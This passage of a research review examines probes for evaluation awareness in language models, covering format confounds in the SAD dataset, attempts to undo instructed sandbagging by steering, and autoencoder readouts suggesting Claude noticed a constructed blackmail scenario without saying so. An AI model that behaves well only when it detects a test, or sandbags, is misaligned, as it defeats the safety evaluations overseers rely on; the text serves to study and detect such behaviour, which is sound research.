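With the best probes, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95, although the detector had never seen a labelled error. The detector did worse on the three sets of questions where the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob, which suggests it wasn't responding only to the name. But even there the AUROC was usually above 0.7, so some of the signal probably came from differences other than the errors. An alarm from such a detector is a reason to check the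 model's answer another way, but not evidence that the model lied.

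## What do evaluation-awareness probes show about situational awareness?

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its current circumstances. Evaluation awareness is the part that concerns whether it is being tested. Developers learn little from safety tests if a model behaves well only when it notices a test. Asking the model whether it has noticed one suggests that it is being tested, so researchers have turned to probes.

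Many studies of evaluation awareness score their probes on one part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. This part has 200 prompts labeled "testing" and 200 labeled "deployment", meaning real use. One deployment prompt asks for a lecture on the critical path method, a technique for planning projects.

A probe can do well on SAD by detecting vocabulary, without detecting any concept of testing. Noël describes the testing half of SAD as synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment half as real users' requests. A simple classifier given only the words in each prompt, without their order, separated the halves with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" and "would" indicated testing, and "write" and "me" indicated deployment.

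### The first probe study

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built the first probes for evaluation awareness, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their preferred probe from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each paired once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations at the two answers. To score a new prompt, they projected every token's activation onto this direction and took the average.

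Both versions of each question mention an evaluation, so the contrast is between two answers, not between a test and real use. The direction might represent something as general as agreeing or answering correctly. This is more plausible because another of their probes, built from true-or-false questions about facts, such as whether cells are the complex units of life, had an AUROC of 0.795 on SAD. The probe built from questions about evaluation scored 0.816. Both figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used SAD to choose the best of 80 layers. Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, but none of these baselines tests whether vocabulary could explain the probes' scores.

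The researchers then tried the probes on other datasets, using school maths problems and expert exam questions as examples of tests, and real users' requests as examples of deployment. The probe built from the evaluation questions transferred best. Its mistakes included real requests that looked like benchmark problems, such as one to find the least common values in a list of numbers.

They also tried to use the probe to undo sandbagging. Llama answered 58.6 per cent of a set of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6 per cent when the prompt told it to do badly. They measured how much of the loss each remedy recovered:

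share recovered = (new accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 0.05. Telling the model in an added sentence that it was now in deployment and didn't need to worry about being shut down recovered 0.83, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 51 per cent. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 0.25, but a feature for Japanese emoticons reached 0.22, so disruption may account for much of that effect.

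Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't use its representation of evaluation to sandbag. Sandbagging hardly required that representation in their setup, because the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated and instructed it to get answers wrong. The result therefore provides little evidence about what Llama would do if it had to recognize a test without being told.

### Crossing format with context

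Tests and real requests usually differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026) separated format from purpose by using four sets of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* The "standard" probe was trained only on benchmark questions and users' messages, which is the usual contrast. The "paired" probe was trained on all four sets. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as evaluation.

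| Prompts | Format | Label | Standard probe (%) | Paired probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | Evaluation | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| First lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark | Conversational | Evaluation | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' messages to a chatbot | Conversational | Deployment | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Benchmark | Deployment | 94.5 | 7.2 |

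Format and context always agree in the standard training data, so this is another case of aliasing, and the probe tracked the format. Length can't explain the result, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets. Formal language can't explain it either, because when a language model rewrote users' messages in an academic tone but left them as free text, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

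Some of the rewritten questions accidentally included an answer, which hid part of the problem. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe flagged only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites.

### Does paired training repair the probe?

Both deployment sets come from ShareGPT, a collection of chats whose subjects and requests stay the same when the format changes. The paired probe's apparent success could therefore come from learning to recognise those subjects and requests.

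The conversational "tests" are also doubtful, because Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue, without the question that made it part of a benchmark. An opening line from an everyday conversation doesn't test anything, so the standard probe's 0 per cent may be reasonable. The paired probe's 100 per cent suggests that it detected the dataset. These lines were also shorter than the other prompts.

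Caution is needed because a linear probe could learn any division of the four sources into two groups, whether or not the division meant anything. A flat boundary can split four points into any two groups if the points don't all lie in one plane. Four sources with distinct average activations are much like four such points in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space.

Researchers could check for this by training a control probe to separate benchmark questions and users' messages from the dialogue lines and rewritten messages. That grouping is the XOR of format and context. If the control probe did almost as well as the paired probe, the paired probe's success would show only that the four sources are distinguishable. A more direct test would use new sources, such as real messages from a different collection and benchmark questions rewritten as chat messages.

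### What a low score can hide

If a safety test takes the form of a conversation and the standard probe flags nothing, the model may still have recognized the test, because a probe that responds to format would flag nothing in either case. A negative result is evidence that the model took the conversation for real use only if the probe has already detected awareness in similar conversations, such as ones where the model later says it suspects a test.

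Differences in format may also explain why studies disagree about safety benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified these shares of four sets of deception tests as evaluation:

- 37 per cent of short scenarios that reward lying
- 81 per cent of role-play scenarios
- 94 per cent of questions with an instruction to sandbag
- 100 per cent of transcripts about insider trading

Devbunova found that neither the standard nor the paired probe flagged any prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. These requests are direct and written in free text, like ordinary messages to a chatbot, whereas many of the deception tests are long scripted scenes or multiple-choice questions. The studies also used different models and training data, and Nguyen and colleagues set their threshold using SAD, whose test prompts are heavily formatted. The percentages show how each probe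 classifies different kinds of text, but they can't show whether either model recognised the tests.

### When the format changes, does the probe survive?

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared 37 open models, first by asking them whether transcripts came from an evaluation. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

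This ability largely disappeared on Devbunova's four sets of prompts, where the best model scored 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508.

The probes seemed much more robust. The researchers trained one on Gemma's activations for the original SAD prompts and tested it on altered versions of other SAD prompts.

| Version of the prompts | Accuracy of Gemma's answers | AUROC of the probe |
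|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.575 | 0.996 |
| With a request to answer in a fixed format | 0.510 | 0.983 |
| With a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing | 0.427 | 0.991 |
| With the same statement and a warning that training could change its values | 0.338 | 0.991 |

Nayan and colleagues conclude that the altered prompts disrupt the model's answer but not its internal representation of the difference between evaluation and deployment. The alterations are a weak test of this, because each one adds the same fixed text to every prompt and leaves the original wording in place. If the extra text shifts every activation by roughly the same amount c, the probe's score becomes

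w·(h + c) + b = (w·h + b) + w·c

The last term is the same for every prompt, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change. A probe that detected SAD's vocabulary would also pass this test.

Gemma's accuracy may have fallen simply because it treated the statement about testing as true. With the statement included, it answered "testing" 42 percentage points more often, and its accuracy rose by 28 points on the test prompts but fell by 57 on the deployment prompts. The labels still recorded where the original prompt came from, so answering "testing" on a deployment prompt counted as an error.

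Devbunova's prompts are also harder for probes. For ten Gemma models, probes built with Nguyen and colleagues' method scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on them, even at each model's best layer. Part of the signal in the activations therefore survives a change of format, but the scores are far below 0.98, and some of the remaining signal could reflect where the text came from.

Steering had mixed effects. When Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards "evaluation" at three layers, its AUROC on the transcripts fell from 0.676 to 0.552, while steering in a random direction left it at 0.685. When they steered away from "evaluation", the AUROC fell to 0.601, but a random direction lowered it almost as much, to 0.608.

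Pushing towards "evaluation" also raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing towards "deployment" lowered it by the same amount. A model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested would be expected to do the opposite. By contrast, telling 35 models that a grader would assess the response lowered their average compliance by 4.8 points, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. The direction affects safety behaviour, but apparently not in the way that a belief about being tested would.

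### From format to context in larger models

Larger models may rely less on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters to decide whether a text came from a test or from real use, and to explain why. Another language model then sorted the explanations.

| Model | Format or artificial details (%) | Recognising a benchmark or inferring the text's purpose (%) |
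|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 69.5 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0 | 32.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0 | 37.0 |

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so the researchers also measured how much each token contributed to the choice between "Evaluation" and "Deployment". They used integrated gradients, a method that gradually replaces a blank input with the real one and adds up each token's effect on the answer. The top 5 per cent of tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the total effect in Phi-3 Mini and about 45 per cent in the larger Phi-3 Medium. This fits the idea that larger models use more of the text, but the comparison covers only two models, and evidence spread over many tokens can still be superficial.

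Singh and Chaudhary also tried to make the models change their answer from "evaluation" to "deployment". Rewriting prompts to sound like real requests changed 48 per cent of the answers, steering changed 27 per cent, and the two together changed about 70 per cent. After a convincing rewrite, "deployment" is a sensible description of the text, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model has stopped noticing that a researcher is testing it.

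Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, built probes for 11 models. The probes usually separated SAD's prompts better than the models' own answers did. They worked best near the last layer in several smaller Qwen and Gemma models, but in a very early layer in the two largest Qwen models. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models represent evaluation more abstractly and so make it available in earlier layers.

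The position of the best layer is too uncertain to support much of a theory. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer typically moved across about a quarter of the network, and in one case across 83 per cent. In Manek's results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best "layer" appears to be the input to the first of 48 layers, where the activations are just the embeddings of separate tokens. A probe there can't detect an abstract understanding of context, because the model hasn't yet combined information from different tokens. Yet its AUROC was 0.754, about as good as many scores that researchers have taken as signs of evaluation awareness.

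### Awareness that models don't state

A model might recognise a test and not mention it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared probe scores with what six open models wrote. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Every probe separated real users' messages from MASK prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer.

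The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model rated their replies to 1,000 MASK prompts from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of it), and gave at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies a 0. The correlation between the probe's score and this rating did not exceed 0.19 at any layer. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was no better than a random direction's.

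This is weaker evidence than it seems of a gap between what the models represent and what they say. All the prompts came from one benchmark and almost all the ratings were 0, which left little variation for the probe to predict. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average rating by up to about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. So steering can make a model talk about tests, but at the highest strengths the added vector was about as large as the activations.

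Anthropic researchers tried to read unstated awareness directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model, V, to describe an activation in words and another, R, to rebuild the activation from the description. Training reduced the average error:

error = |h − R(V(h))|²

The descriptions can reveal things the researchers hadn't thought to look for, because nobody has to choose a concept or label examples in advance. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. It declined to blackmail him and didn't mention a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

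The researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts counted as aware. In seven of those ten, Claude never said that it was being tested, so the descriptions showed signs of awareness that it had not stated.

How strong these signs are depends on the rate of false alarms. If a fraction q of descriptions mention a test by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a transcript is

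1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

An error in one description out of 1,000 would be enough to flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. In a sample of 50 real programming sessions, the method flagged 2 (4 per cent), but with so few sessions the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. A flag rate only slightly above 5 per cent on an evaluation is therefore weak evidence.

Two further checks went as expected. Steering Claude towards evaluation awareness increased the number of flagged transcripts, and steering away reduced it. Rewriting test prompts to seem more realistic reduced that number or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where the researchers tried this. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab.

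Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the percentages only to compare conditions. They have no evidence that 20 per cent means Claude believes it is being tested 20 per cent of the time, and they call the rule of one mention in 50 tokens arbitrary. The descriptions also contain many false details and can miss awareness. In the blackmail evaluation overall, Claude mentioned a test more often than the readouts detected one, probably because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage.

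### Recognising a test and being in one

In the two flagged programming sessions, Claude was discussing how to design evaluations and was not taking a test itself. Other descriptions that counted as awareness included "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a programming benchmark, but a model can recognise a benchmark question without concluding anything about its own situation.

"This text looks like a test" and "I am being tested now" can come apart in both directions:

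| Situation | The text looks like a test | The model is being tested |
|---|---|---|
| A student pastes in an exam question and asks for help | Yes | No |
| A developer replays a customer's request to check the answer | No | Yes |

The labels in SAD and similar datasets record where a text came from. But researchers are testing the model whenever they run these prompts, even when the prompt is a real customer's message. A model that realized this would believe it was being tested in both halves of the dataset. A probe that detected only this belief would have an AUROC of about 0.5, so the high scores must come from something that differs between the texts.

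Separating the two ideas requires prompts that contain evidence about the model's own situation. Suppose every prompt describes two systems, Atlas and Birch, one being tested and the other serving customers, and gives the model one of the two names.

| The model's name | System under test | Is the model being tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Atlas | Yes |
| Atlas | Birch | No |
| Birch | Atlas | No |
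| Birch | Birch | Yes |

Every prompt mentions a test, so the word "test" doesn't distinguish one prompt from another. The answer depends on the combination of both columns, like the colour of a disc in Othello, so a linear probe could succeed only if the activations contained that combination.

Researchers would then pair each of the four versions with benchmark questions and with ordinary requests. The output of a probe for text that looks like a test would change with the kind of question, while the output of a probe for the model's own situation would match the last column. The second probe might have learned only the wording about Atlas and Birch, so researchers would have to test it on other kinds of evidence, such as a log showing that replies go to a grader.

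Even a successful probe might detect only that the two names match. To test whether the model applies the conclusion to itself, researchers could take the part of the activation that the probe reads in one prompt and copy it into another. The second prompt would give the model a task where being tested matters, such as deciding whether to send an email that would reach a real customer only if the model were deployed. If the model applies the conclusion to itself, the copying should change its decision but not its answers about which system is being tested. The labels would still reflect only what the prompt said, and a suspicious model might decide that the whole story was a test.

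None of the studies above ran this experiment. The prompts about a "real user" and an "AI evaluator" come closest, because they change the model's apparent situation and keep the task the same. But Heidari and colleagues used them only to build the probe. They then tested it on real users' messages and MASK prompts, which differ in the kind of text as well as the apparent situation.
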